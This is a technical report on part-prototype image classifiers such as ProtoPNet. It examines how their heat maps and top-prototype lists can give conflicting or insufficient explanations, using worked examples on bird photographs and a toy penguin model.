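# Conflicting explanations in part-based and prototype image classifiers

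## How part-prototype classifiers decide and explain

A part-prototype classifier is an image classifier that scores classes by how closely parts of an image match learned examples, called prototypes. When it labels a photograph "red-bellied woodpecker", it can also show the matches behind the label, such as the bird's head resembling the head in a certain training photograph and its wing resembling another wing. Most image classifiers can't do this. A deep neural network computes a class from pixels using millions of learned numbers, and explaining the label requires applying a second method afterwards, such as a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affect the output. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc, and they can be wrong because they only approximate how the network works.

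Part-prototype classifiers compare an image with examples as part of calculating its class, which is why their makers describe them as interpretable by design. Researchers usually test them on bird species and car models, but have also applied them to medical images, a use that *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys.

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the Prototypical Part Network (ProtoPNet), from which most of the other models descend. They wanted a network that reasons roughly as an ornithologist or a radiologist does, by pointing at part of a picture and comparing it with a typical case. An earlier network by some of the same researchers compared whole images with whole prototypes. It used a decoder, a component that draws a picture from a vector, to show each prototype, but on natural photographs the drawings were unrealistic. ProtoPNet drops the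 decoder and compares parts of images instead.

### One photograph, from pixels to score

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and traced how the trained model classified a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker.

The model takes in a photograph at 224 by 224 pixels. Its backbone, the deep network that does the first and largest part of the processing, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The backbone is an ordinary image network that has learned general visual features from training on the ImageNet collection, with two small layers added on top. Its output vectors lie in a space called the latent space, and in all later steps "similar" means close together in that space.

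Each prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten per species, so 2,000 for the birds, and it measures the distance from every prototype to every one of the 49 grid vectors, some 98,000 comparisons for one photograph. It then converts each distance d into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, 0.1 gives 2.4, 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. The curve is steep near zero, so a few very close matches can outweigh many weak ones.

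The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for a prototype. This is the prototype's activation for the image, which Chen and colleagues interpret as how strongly the part is present somewhere in the picture. The best match for a wing prototype may be anywhere on the grid, and a second wing in the picture adds nothing to the activation.

The final component is the classification head, a single linear layer. For each class, it multiplies every prototype's activation by a weight and adds up the products. Each product is that prototype's contribution to the class. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the bird's head matches a red-bellied woodpecker prototype and contributes 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 points to that class. The wing contributes 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, and a third prototype contributes 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310. The class total over all prototypes is 32.736. For the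 red-cockaded woodpecker, the best-matching prototype has an activation of only 2.452, and the class total is 16.886. The model picks the class with the highest total. The softmax function also converts the totals into probabilities, and a lead of almost 16 points becomes odds of more than seven million to one between these two species.

The three matches printed for the winning class add up to 16.929 points, just over half of its total. The rest comes from prototypes that the example doesn't show.

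### How the prototypes come about

The model learns its prototypes from photographs labeled only by species, with no labels for parts such as beaks or wing bars. Training runs in three stages, which can repeat.

In the first stage the backbone and the prototypes change together while the head stays frozen, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The quantity that training reduces is

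classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two extra terms. The cluster cost takes, for each training image, the smallest squared distance between any of its grid vectors and any prototype of its own class, and averages this over all images. Reducing it pulls prototypes and image parts of the same class together. The separation cost does the same with the prototypes of all the other classes and puts a minus sign in front, so reducing it pushes foreign prototypes away. Freezing the head adds pressure in the same direction, because a sparrow photograph that comes too close to a warbler prototype loses points for "sparrow" and the classification loss goes up.

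These costs constrain the prototypes only loosely. An image satisfies the cluster cost if one of its patches closely matches one prototype. Neither cost measures whether a person would find the matching patches alike, or whether a class's ten prototypes pick out ten different parts.

After the first stage a prototype is a point in latent space with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, supplies the picture. It replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from any training image of the same class:

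prototype ← the vector z, among all grid vectors of training images of that class, for which ‖z − prototype‖ is smallest

After this step, the prototype is identical to the vector of a patch in a real photograph, and the model can display that patch. Otherwise, the "that" in "looks like that" would not refer to a specific patch.

Moving 2,000 vectors could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves each prototype only a short way compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch, and a few further conditions hold, no class total changes for the worse by more than m′ × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the prototypes may move. A prediction will not change if its lead is at least twice this amount. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is between 14 and 16 points, about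 the size of the woodpecker's lead over its rival. The guarantee therefore covers only confident predictions, and only their labels. It does not show that a projected prototype still represents what the trained one did.

In the third stage, the backbone and the prototypes are frozen and the head's weights are adjusted. A penalty on the weights between a prototype and the classes it does not belong to drives them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid arguments of the form "this is a warbler because it has a patch that is not typical of sparrows", which they called negative reasoning. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* that the phrase has two meanings in the literature. In ProtoPNet it means a negative weight on a part that is present, while elsewhere it means evidence from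 a part that is absent, such as a bird's lack of an eye stripe. This report uses the second meaning unless otherwise noted.

Across six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and with two older backbones it was slightly higher. This made the approach attractive because it seemed to provide explanations with little loss of accuracy.

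### Heat map, list and weight table

*Deep Prototype Learning* distinguishes models that only use prototypes to compute a prediction from models that present them to the user as reasons. ProtoPNet and its relatives present prototypes as reasons in three forms, which people often lump together as "the explanation".

One form of explanation is the heat map, which covers one prototype in one image. The similarities between the prototype and the 49 grid cells form a 7 by 7 picture, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph and lays over it in colour. The brightest region is supposed to be the part that resembles the prototype. To make the picture of the prototype itself, the software also enlarges the similarity map for the training photograph that supplied it, keeps the pixels in the top five per cent, and crops the smallest rectangle around them. Critics have attacked the enlargement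 step, which the model does not use to classify the image.

A decision can also be explained by a list of prototypes for the image, usually those with the highest activations, each shown next to the training patch it came from. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, treat this list as ProtoPNet's explanation proper. They note that a list of the top k prototypes gives k exact activations and implies that every other prototype has an activation no higher than the lowest one listed. The number k is chosen beforehand, regardless of how many prototypes the particular decision needed.

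Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, describe ProtoPNet's explanation differently, as all the prototypes with their weighted scores. For the bird model, that is 2,000 entries per photograph, which is too many to read in practice, so users get the short list. The difference between the two descriptions matters because a claim that holds for the full set of scores may not hold for the short list.

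The weight table records how much each prototype counts for each class, and it is the same for every image. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, it has 400,000 entries, most of them close to zero after the third stage of training. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues call this kind of overview a global explanation and the located prototypes for a single image a local one. The weight table alone does not explain any particular label, since it contains no activations. A list of activations alone is also incomplete, because without the weights a reader cannot tell whether the most similar part also counted most. In the woodpecker example, the three weights are nearly equal, so the order is the same with or without them, but the two orders can differ in other cases.

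### The later designs

Dozens of models have followed, and nearly all keep the sequence of backbone, comparison and head. They differ mainly in how they measure similarity and how the head uses the scores.

ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees*, replaces the linear head with a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. An image goes right with probability exp(−d), where d is the distance between the prototype and its best-matching patch in the image, and left with the remaining probability, so every image reaches every leaf with some weight. The prediction is the weighted average of the class probabilities stored at the leaves. A left turn means the part is missing, so the model uses negative reasoning in the sense used here. In Nauta and colleagues' example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye identify a scarlet tanager.

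*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) introduced ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes from a common pool. Each class has a number of slots, and the model learns which prototype fills each one. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), ProtoPool also changes the activation by subtracting the average similarity over the whole grid from the highest one, so a prototype that matches everything a little (sky, for example) scores low. TesNet, from *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (2021), compares directions in latent space instead of distances, and trains each class's prototypes to point in different directions.

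In PIP-Net, a softmax at each grid position divides a total score of 1 among all the prototypes. The head cannot use negative weights, so the presence of a part can raise a class's score but never lower it. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which applies prototypes to vision transformers, a newer kind of backbone that handles an image as a set of small tiles. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of several sub-prototypes that match neighbouring tiles, and its score is the sum of their similarities.

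Two designs from 2026 illustrate recent directions in the field. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged and fits a fixed vocabulary of prototypes, called a codebook, to the vectors the backbone already produces. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the prototypes before training, as perpendicular axes with a separate set for each class, and trains the backbone to fit them. The head then picks the class whose fixed anchor point is nearest.

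| Design | Similarity measure | Head | Link to training patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), best match | Linear; weights to other classes pushed towards zero | Projection |
| ProtoTree | exp(−d), best match | Soft decision tree | Projection, once, after training |
| ProtoPool | Log-similarity as in ProtoPNet, best match minus average | Linear, over slots filled from a shared pool | Projection |
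| TesNet | Dot product (cosine), best match | Linear, as in ProtoPNet | Projection |
| PIP-Net | Softmax across prototypes, best match | Linear, no negative weights | None |
| ProtoViT | Sum of cosine similarities over sub-prototypes | Linear, as in ProtoPNet | Projection |
| ProtoQuant | Sharpened softmax of cosine similarities, best match | Linear, no negative weights | Codebook fitted to training vectors |
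| OPAL | Softmax across prototypes, best match | Nearest fixed class anchor | None |

The surveys sometimes label these measures differently. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) lists TesNet under its own geometrical term, while *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) lists it as cosine. Both also cover models that represent each prototype as a probability distribution instead of a point. Saralajew and colleagues revise an older probabilistic design, Classification-by-Components, in which prototypes don't belong to any class.

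The meaning of a high score depends on the similarity measure. In ProtoPNet, a prototype's activation depends on a single distance, so adding another prototype to the model doesn't change it. A softmax instead scores each prototype relative to the others for each patch. A score near 1 then means that the prototype fits the patch much better than the rest do, but it may still fit poorly, so the score shouldn't be read as a measure of how similar the two are.

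The right-hand column of the table reflects a disagreement among researchers. Ma and colleagues argue that without projection, or something equivalent, prototypes are arbitrary vectors with no clear meaning. The nearest training patch can always be displayed, but it may be any distance from the vector the model uses. For this reason, they don't consider ProtoPFormer, another transformer-based design, inherently interpretable. ProtoPFormer omits projection because applying it lowered accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues observe that newer designs have nonetheless tended to drop the step. Ma and colleagues' objection seems sound for prototypes that work by distance. It applies less to PIP-Net, where training drives the scores towards 0 or 1 and a displayed patch with a score near 1 is a full match by the model's own measure. Even in PIP-Net, the patch is an illustration chosen afterwards, whereas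 in ProtoPNet the patch's vector is used in the calculation.

### The claim to be faithful, and what would count against it

Chen and colleagues made the founding claim that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". They wrote that post-hoc methods, by contrast, do not explain how a network reaches its decisions. Later authors repeated the claim in stronger terms. Nauta and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a ProtoTree "faithfully shows its entire classification behaviour", and the *PIP-Net* paper argues that a direct link from prototypes to classes prevents unfaithful explanations.

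In this claim, a model is interpretable if people can understand its behaviour and predictions, a definition Saralajew and colleagues adopt from a textbook by Christoph Molnar. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, whether or not it persuades anyone. Either property can occur without the other. A printout of all 2,000 activations and 400,000 weights would be completely faithful, but it wouldn't help most readers understand the model. A sentence about the woodpecker's red crown is easy to understand but may have nothing to do with the calculation.

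Papers differ on what makes a model interpretable. Ma and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable when its prototypes are directly interpretable and a person can check all the calculations, which puts more weight on faithfulness. *Birds look like cars* (2025) sets the goal of a "semantically coherent, human-understandable representation", which a model could fail to meet even if it satisfied Ma and colleagues' definition.

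The founding claim is true of the arithmetic in the classification head. The 7.669 points for the woodpecker's head did enter the total, whereas a post-hoc method cannot guarantee that the scores it reports were part of the model's computation. But "this head looks like that head" also suggests to a user that the coloured pixels produced the match, that a small distance in latent space means a likeness a person would recognise, and that the few matches displayed determined the label. None of these follows from the model's use of prototypes, so each has to be checked separately.

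One way to check is to look for conflicts. A conflict here is a pair of explanations of the same decision that would give a reader incompatible beliefs about what the model used or how it would behave. For example, one heat map might place a prototype's match on a bird's head, while another map for the same prototype and photograph places it on the tail. At least one of the maps must then be wrong about the model.

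Two explanations can conflict even when both are true. For example, "the wing was the most similar part" and "the head contributed most to the score" can both be true of one photograph. But someone who reads only the first will probably conclude that the wing decided the classification, while someone who reads only the second will probably conclude that the head did. Such cases count as conflicts here because the purpose of an explanation is to give its reader correct beliefs about the model.

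Having several compatible explanations for one decision is different and harmless. "The head contributed 7.669 points" and "the wing contributed 4.950 points" are both partial accounts of the woodpecker decision, and a reader who has both knows more. Any decision that sums many contributions has many true partial descriptions, which is not a flaw in the model. Problems arise when readers mistake a partial account for a complete one. Nauta and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2020, when they warned that local explanations "can be unstable and contradicting" and offered the printed tree, which is the same for every image, as the remedy.

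Conversely, one explanation can fit two different decisions. Soria and colleagues showed in 2025 that two images can share the same list of top prototypes and still receive different labels. Every item on the list may be correct, but a short list of matches is usually not a sufficient explanation, which is a set of stated facts about an image that guarantees the decision whatever else holds. The three matches printed for the winning woodpecker limit the score of its rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker, only in that none of the rival's prototypes can have an activation above 3.890. If the rival's remaining weights resemble the three that Chen and colleagues printed, ten prototypes at that level would give it about 41 points, more than the winning 32.736.

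## Heat maps that place the same prototype on different pixels

The heat map is the only one of ProtoPNet's three forms of explanation that shows where in the photograph a prototype matched. The model computes a grid of similarities, not a location in pixels. Separate software enlarges the grid, giving each cell a square of 32 by 32 pixels and smoothing the edges with bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging photographs. ProtoTree's software sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the grid, so the two programs would draw different maps from identical similarities.

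Both programs assume that each cell of the grid describes the part of the photograph in the same position. Chen and colleagues justified the map by noting that it "preserves the spatial relation of the convolutional output". The map does preserve the layout of the grid, but a user wants to know about the photograph. The two might roughly agree, because a convolutional layer computes each number from a small window of the layer before. However, the pixels that a grid cell depends on, called its receptive field, can grow over many layers to cover a large share of the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most backbones used for these models, the average receptive field is the entire photograph. The smallest average, in VGG19, is about 70 per cent of it.

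The classifier does not use the positions of the 49 cells. Shuffling them would leave every activation and class score unchanged, but it would move the heat maps.

### Nine pixels and two convolutions

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves with a small example that the assumption about position can fail completely. The image is a 3 by 3 grid of zeros with a 1 in the top-left corner. It passes through two convolutional layers, each using a 3 by 3 window of weights in which the top-left weight is 1 and the other eight are 0. Each layer gives every position the value that was one step up and one step to the left.

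The first layer moves its window one step at a time, with a border of zeros around the image, and the lit pixel ends up in the centre. The second layer copies in the same way but moves two steps at a time, which shrinks the output to 2 by 2. The bottom-right cell copies the centre, and the other three copy zeros from the border.

```
image       after layer 1     after layer 2
1 0 0           0 0 0              0 0
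0 0 0           0 1 0              0 1
0 0 0           0 0 0
```

Enlarging this output to 3 by 3 highlights the bottom-right corner, although only the top-left pixel affects the output. An enlarged heat map is therefore not guaranteed to highlight the pixels that affect the output. Trained backbones don't have weights like these, so the example doesn't show how inaccurate real maps are.

Wolf and colleagues also judge the maps by a set of axioms for attribution methods, which give each pixel a share of some output. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for any pixel that has no effect, but in the counterexample the bottom-right pixel has no effect and gets the highest share. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the change in the output. A prototype's distance comes from a single grid cell, but the map colours all 49, so its total doesn't correspond to any quantity in the model.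 Sensitivity requires a non-zero share for any pixel whose change alters the output. The usual crop to the top five per cent can violate this axiom because it discards the other 95 per cent of pixels even if they affect the output.

They also object to the logarithm in ProtoPNet's similarity score, which makes the class totals a non-linear function of the distances. This seems a lesser fault, because the totals are still exactly linear in the activations, which are what users see.

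### Shapley values for a prototype's distance

Wolf and colleagues' alternative, ProtoPFaith, keeps the prototypes and the comparison, drops the logarithm, and replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n pixels. For any set S of pixels, f(S) is the prototype's squared distance to its nearest grid vector when the pixels in S are present and a fixed baseline value replaces all the others. Pixel i receives

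ψᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out pixel i. In words, this is the average change in distance from adding the pixel, over every order in which one could add the pixels. The values sum to the distance for the photograph minus the distance for the baseline image, which satisfies completeness. A pixel that never changes the distance gets zero, which satisfies the dummy axiom.

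A photograph has too many sets of pixels to try them all, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation called DASP. DASP represents the sets of a given size by a mean and a variance and passes these through the network together. Even so, one map took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

To compare the two kinds of map, Wolf and colleagues took the training photograph that supplied each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero by construction. They set its pixels to 0 one at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map ranks the most important pixels first, the distance should grow quickly. The score is the negative of the summed growth, so lower is better. They tested five backbones on bird photographs, dog photographs and chest X-rays, in eight combinations.

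| Images | Backbone | Enlarged map | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNeXt50 | −0.00045 | −3.72 |
| Birds | ResNet50 | −0.00022 | −2.85 |
| Birds | Wide-ResNet50 | −0.00083 | −3.08 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.00177 | −1.85 |
| Dogs | ResNet50 | −0.00052 | −3.01 |
| Dogs | Wide-ResNet50 | −0.00072 | −3.01 |
| X-rays | ConvNet | −0.00136 | −8.82 |
| X-rays | ResNet | −0.00001 | −31.91 |

ProtoPFaith does better by a factor of more than a thousand in every row. In the last row, the model had collapsed to three distinct prototypes, and the duplicates exaggerate the gap. The test also somewhat favours ProtoPFaith by design, because it replaces pixels and records the change in distance, which is how Shapley values are defined. An enlarged grid, by contrast, gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same value, so the first pixels removed are all in one small spot.

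On the X-rays, the enlarged maps placed almost all the pneumonia prototypes in the background, while ProtoPFaith's maps covered parts of the lungs. On birds and dogs, ProtoPFaith's maps often highlighted the head or body but also covered large areas of background. Wolf and colleagues infer that a prototype draws on most of the photograph, which would mean that no small crop can show what it represents.

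A second Shapley map could conflict with the first, however, because the values depend on the baseline. Unless the two baseline images are equally far from the prototype, replacing a black baseline with a grey or blurred one changes the total that the values must add up to, so the map must change too. If a bird has a black eye stripe, replacing the stripe with a black baseline changes nothing, so its pixels get exactly zero however much the prototype depends on them. With a white baseline, the same pixels could get the largest values in the image. Both maps would be correct for their baselines, but a reader who didn't know the baselines would draw incompatible conclusions from them.

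### Prototypes that seem to match branches

Developers use heat maps to check whether a model has learned the background instead of the bird. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree sometimes produce maps that highlight branches, which looks like this fault. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) redrew such maps with two methods that trace the highest similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels. Smoothgrads averages the gradient of the score over noisy copies of the photograph. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs.

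The CUB-200-2011 collection includes an outline of the bird in each photograph, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could count how often a map misses the bird. They took the highest-ranked 2 per cent of pixels in each map and recorded a miss if fewer than 5 per cent of them fell on the bird. The table gives the percentage of misses, first for the prototypes' own pictures and then for the matching patches in test photographs.

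| Model and backbone | Enlarged map | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4 / 51.9 | 8.7 / 14.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.0 / 8.8 | 1.0 / 6.1 | 1.3 / 8.0 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4 / 23.3 | 11.4 / 19.9 | 10.0 / 16.6 |

The enlarged maps place a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its matches on the background, while PRP places only one prototype there. Xu-Darme and colleagues say the enlarged maps give a "false sense of bias". The figures for ProtoPNet change much less between methods. Its photographs were cropped around the bird, so even a badly placed map will usually fall on the bird. With the VGG19 backbone, the better maps still place a tenth of the prototypes off the bird, so some of that bias is probably real. The inventors of PRP had found that ProtoPNet's maps can also hide a real bias, such as dependence on a watermark or another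 artefact.

PRP and Smoothgrads also disagree with each other, at 0.5 and 14.5 per cent respectively for the same ProtoTree matches. A deletion test gives some grounds for preferring PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues masked each map's highest-ranked pixels in small steps, up to 2 per cent of the photograph, and measured how much of the similarity remained on average. For ProtoTree's matches on birds, 95 per cent remained with the enlarged map, 82 per cent with Smoothgrads and 65 per cent with PRP. For ProtoPNet with the same backbone, the figures were 71, 66 and 61 per cent. The enlarged map does worst both times, but the differences are far smaller than a factor of a thousand, so much of the gap in Wolf and colleagues' test is probably due to how they scored it.

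A heat map that highlights the background is therefore weak evidence that the model matched the background. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports that ProtoPNet, trained on a recent transformer backbone, produces maps that mostly highlight areas outside the bird, and treats this as poor interpretability. But the enlarged maps don't show whether the prototypes matched the background or matched the bird and were drawn in the wrong place.

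### Limiting what a grid cell can depend on

Carmichael and colleagues changed the backbone instead of looking for a better way to trace the score. Their model, PixPNet, uses a standard backbone cut off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm computes the exact receptive field of each grid cell, and the map assigns the cell's similarity to every pixel in that field, keeping the highest value where fields overlap. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) also uses computed receptive fields to show what its prototypes represent.

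To test the maps, Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the order each map ranked them, until similarity to the prototype returned to its original level. With one shortened VGG16 backbone, the receptive-field map required 7 per cent of the pixels and the enlarged map 35.5 per cent. With a shortened ResNet50, they required 72.8 and 97.8 per cent. PRP, which did very well on ProtoTree, required all of them. No map has performed best in every test, so a developer choosing between them has to test them on the model in question.

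Small receptive fields reduce accuracy. On uncropped bird photographs, a PixPNet whose cells depend on about 10 per cent of the pixels labelled 75.3 per cent of the birds correctly, and one whose cells depend on 52.5 per cent of the pixels labelled 79.8 per cent correctly. The most accurate version reached 81.8 per cent, but its average receptive field is the whole photograph, so Carmichael and colleagues' claim that only PixPNet truly ties prototypes to parts of the object can't be right for this version.

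A receptive field includes every pixel that could affect the similarity score, but a few pixels can account for most of the score even when the field is very large. In the ResNet50 version of ProtoPNet that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested, masking pixels selected using PRP removed more than four fifths of the similarity on average, though these pixels made up less than 2 per cent of the prototype's own photograph.

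Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, directly measured the influence of pixels outside the highlighted region. For each test bird, they took the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the top tenth of its map. An optimiser then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower the activation as much as possible. If the box held everything the match depended on, these alterations would have no effect. In the table, displacement is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. The last column shows the same two measures after a change in training.

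| Model | Box displacement (%) | Activation lost (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) | Displacement / loss after new training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 → 68.2 | 8.5 / 1.7 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 → 75.8 | 9.0 / 0.1 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 → 76.0 | 30.0 / 8.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 → 70.4 | 20.7 / 1.7 |

These are deliberately computed worst cases, so they show that outside pixels can affect a match, but not how much they do in an ordinary photograph. The loss of activation is also hard to compare across designs. ProtoPNet's logarithm is so steep near an exact match that a small change in distance can halve the score, while TesNet's directional measure has no such steep region. Sacha and colleagues also attribute TesNet's good result to its similarity measure, because removing its special training terms made little difference.

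The new training has two parts. One penalises the model if a prototype's map changes when a mask covers everything outside the highlighted region, which adds about 40 per cent to training time. The other blanks out random rectangles in the training photographs. The rectangles alone helped TesNet, and the two parts together helped every other design except ProtoPool, which barely improved. Accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed.

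### Whether only the picture is wrong

A defender of ProtoPNet can accept all these results and reply that they don't affect the model's decision. Wolf and colleagues say that a linear head applied to the distances faithfully shows how those distances produce the label, whatever heat map is drawn afterwards. Xu-Darme and colleagues likewise accept that a model may classify an image correctly for the right reasons and still display the wrong part. On this view, changing how the heat maps are drawn would fix the problem without changing the model.

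The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues said that the woodpecker's *head* added points to the total, and they identified the head from the map. The same process draws the picture of the prototype, so an error can affect both the "this" and the "that" in "this looks like that". *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, still counts inaccurate pictures of prototypes among the obstacles to interpretability.

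With transformer backbones, there may be no small region that a heat map could correctly highlight, because attention layers mix information among all the patches of the photograph. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested the extent of this mixing by training simple classifiers to predict a bird's attributes, such as bill colour, from a backbone's vectors for one body part. With DINOv3, a recent transformer, the wing's vectors predicted attributes of the head almost as well as the head's own vectors did. Some of this could be due to correlation between wing and head attributes across species. But when Aniraj and colleagues separated the parts before the transformer processed them, each part's own vectors had a larger advantage in predicting its attributes, so mixing must account for much of the original result.

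Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran a similar check on prototype classifiers. They passed each region that an explanation relies on through the transformer with all other patches removed. Accuracy on birds fell from 82.9 to 42.6 per cent for ProtoPNet on a transformer backbone, from 84.0 to 35.7 for ProtoPFormer, and from 82.5 to 0.7 for ProtoViT. After partial retraining, the accuracies were 54.3, 43.1 and 15.4 per cent, respectively. These results are a fairer measure, because a network that has never processed isolated regions may fail for that reason alone.

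Tomczyk and colleagues also did the reverse, covering the highlighted region with a flat average colour and leaving the rest of the photograph alone. In all three models, more than 80 per cent of the evidence assigned to the region remained. The choice of filler affects the result, as it does for Shapley values. With random noise instead of flat colour, ProtoPFormer's figure drops from 84 to 62 per cent. Even at 62 per cent, most of the evidence assigned to the region came from somewhere else. Redrawing the map would not fix this, because any small region would leave out much of what the model used.

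Newer designs therefore restrict the region itself. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation masks to focus each picture on one part of the object, such as the head. This limits how far off an inaccurate map can be, although the masks don't pick out small parts consistently. Tomczyk and colleagues' IsoPartFormer encodes each of six parts from its own patches only. Two parts can interact only in a separate term for that pair, and the class score is the exact sum of all the terms. The contribution it assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, against at most 0.17 for the three prototype models above. It classified 91.9 per cent of the birds correctly, 0.7 points below the same model with unrestricted attention, though its backbone was much larger than those of the three prototype models. The guarantee doesn't cover how the model decides which patches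 make up the head, because that step uses features from the whole bird.

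## One list of prototypes, two opposite decisions

ProtoPNet's list of top prototypes can mislead even when the heat maps are perfectly accurate, because the list leaves out most of what the model adds up. Soria and colleagues showed this in November 2025 with a toy model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

### A royal beak on an emperor penguin

The toy model has a 2 by 2 grid and five prototypes, which are named only to help the reader. The table gives each prototype's activation for two images and its weight for each species.

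| Prototype | First image | Second image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For the first image, the emperor class gets 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 points and the royal class gets 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the model picks "royal penguin". For the second, the royal class again gets 115 points but the emperor class gets 137, so the model picks "emperor penguin".

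Suppose the explanation shows only the most active prototype, which is called a top-1 explanation. For both images, this is the royal beak, with an activation of 8, and a reader can infer only that no other prototype scored higher. Someone who learns that the first bird is a royal penguin because of its royal beak would wrongly expect the same label for the second bird.

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet's reasoning in more detail than a top-1 list, using a scoring sheet for each class that covers all of the class's prototypes. But the full sheet for the royal penguin is also identical for the two images: 5 points for the back and belly, 80 for the beak and 30 for the crests. A scoring sheet for one class can't show whether another class scored higher. To check, a user of the bird model would need the sheets, or at least the totals, for all 200 species.

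Adding the second-highest activation to the list fixes the problem here. In the first image, that activation is 3, for the emperor's neck patch, so the reader knows that the three unlisted prototypes have activations of at most 3. The emperor class does best if the emperor beak and the back and belly are at 3, since both count more for the emperor, and the royal crests are at 0. Even then, the emperor class gets only 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points, against 15 + 80 + 0 = 95 for the royal class, so any image with this two-item list must get the label "royal penguin". With the one-item list, the unlisted activations could be as high as 8, and the emperor class could get 216 points against 120 for the royal class.

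The neck patch repairs the explanation even though it is evidence for the losing class, giving the emperor class 30 points and the royal class none. It helps because it limits the scores of everything below it on the list, especially the emperor beak. If the beak could still score 8, the emperor class could reach 131 points and win. A reader who takes every listed item as a reason for the label would conclude that a yellow neck patch is a sign of a royal penguin, when the model counts it as evidence for an emperor.

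### Lists that guarantee the label

The two-item list is a sufficient explanation. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved for simple yes-or-no classifiers that two decisions sharing a sufficient explanation must be the same, because if the stated facts guarantee a label, every case that fits them gets that label. An explanation that fits two opposite decisions therefore can't be sufficient.

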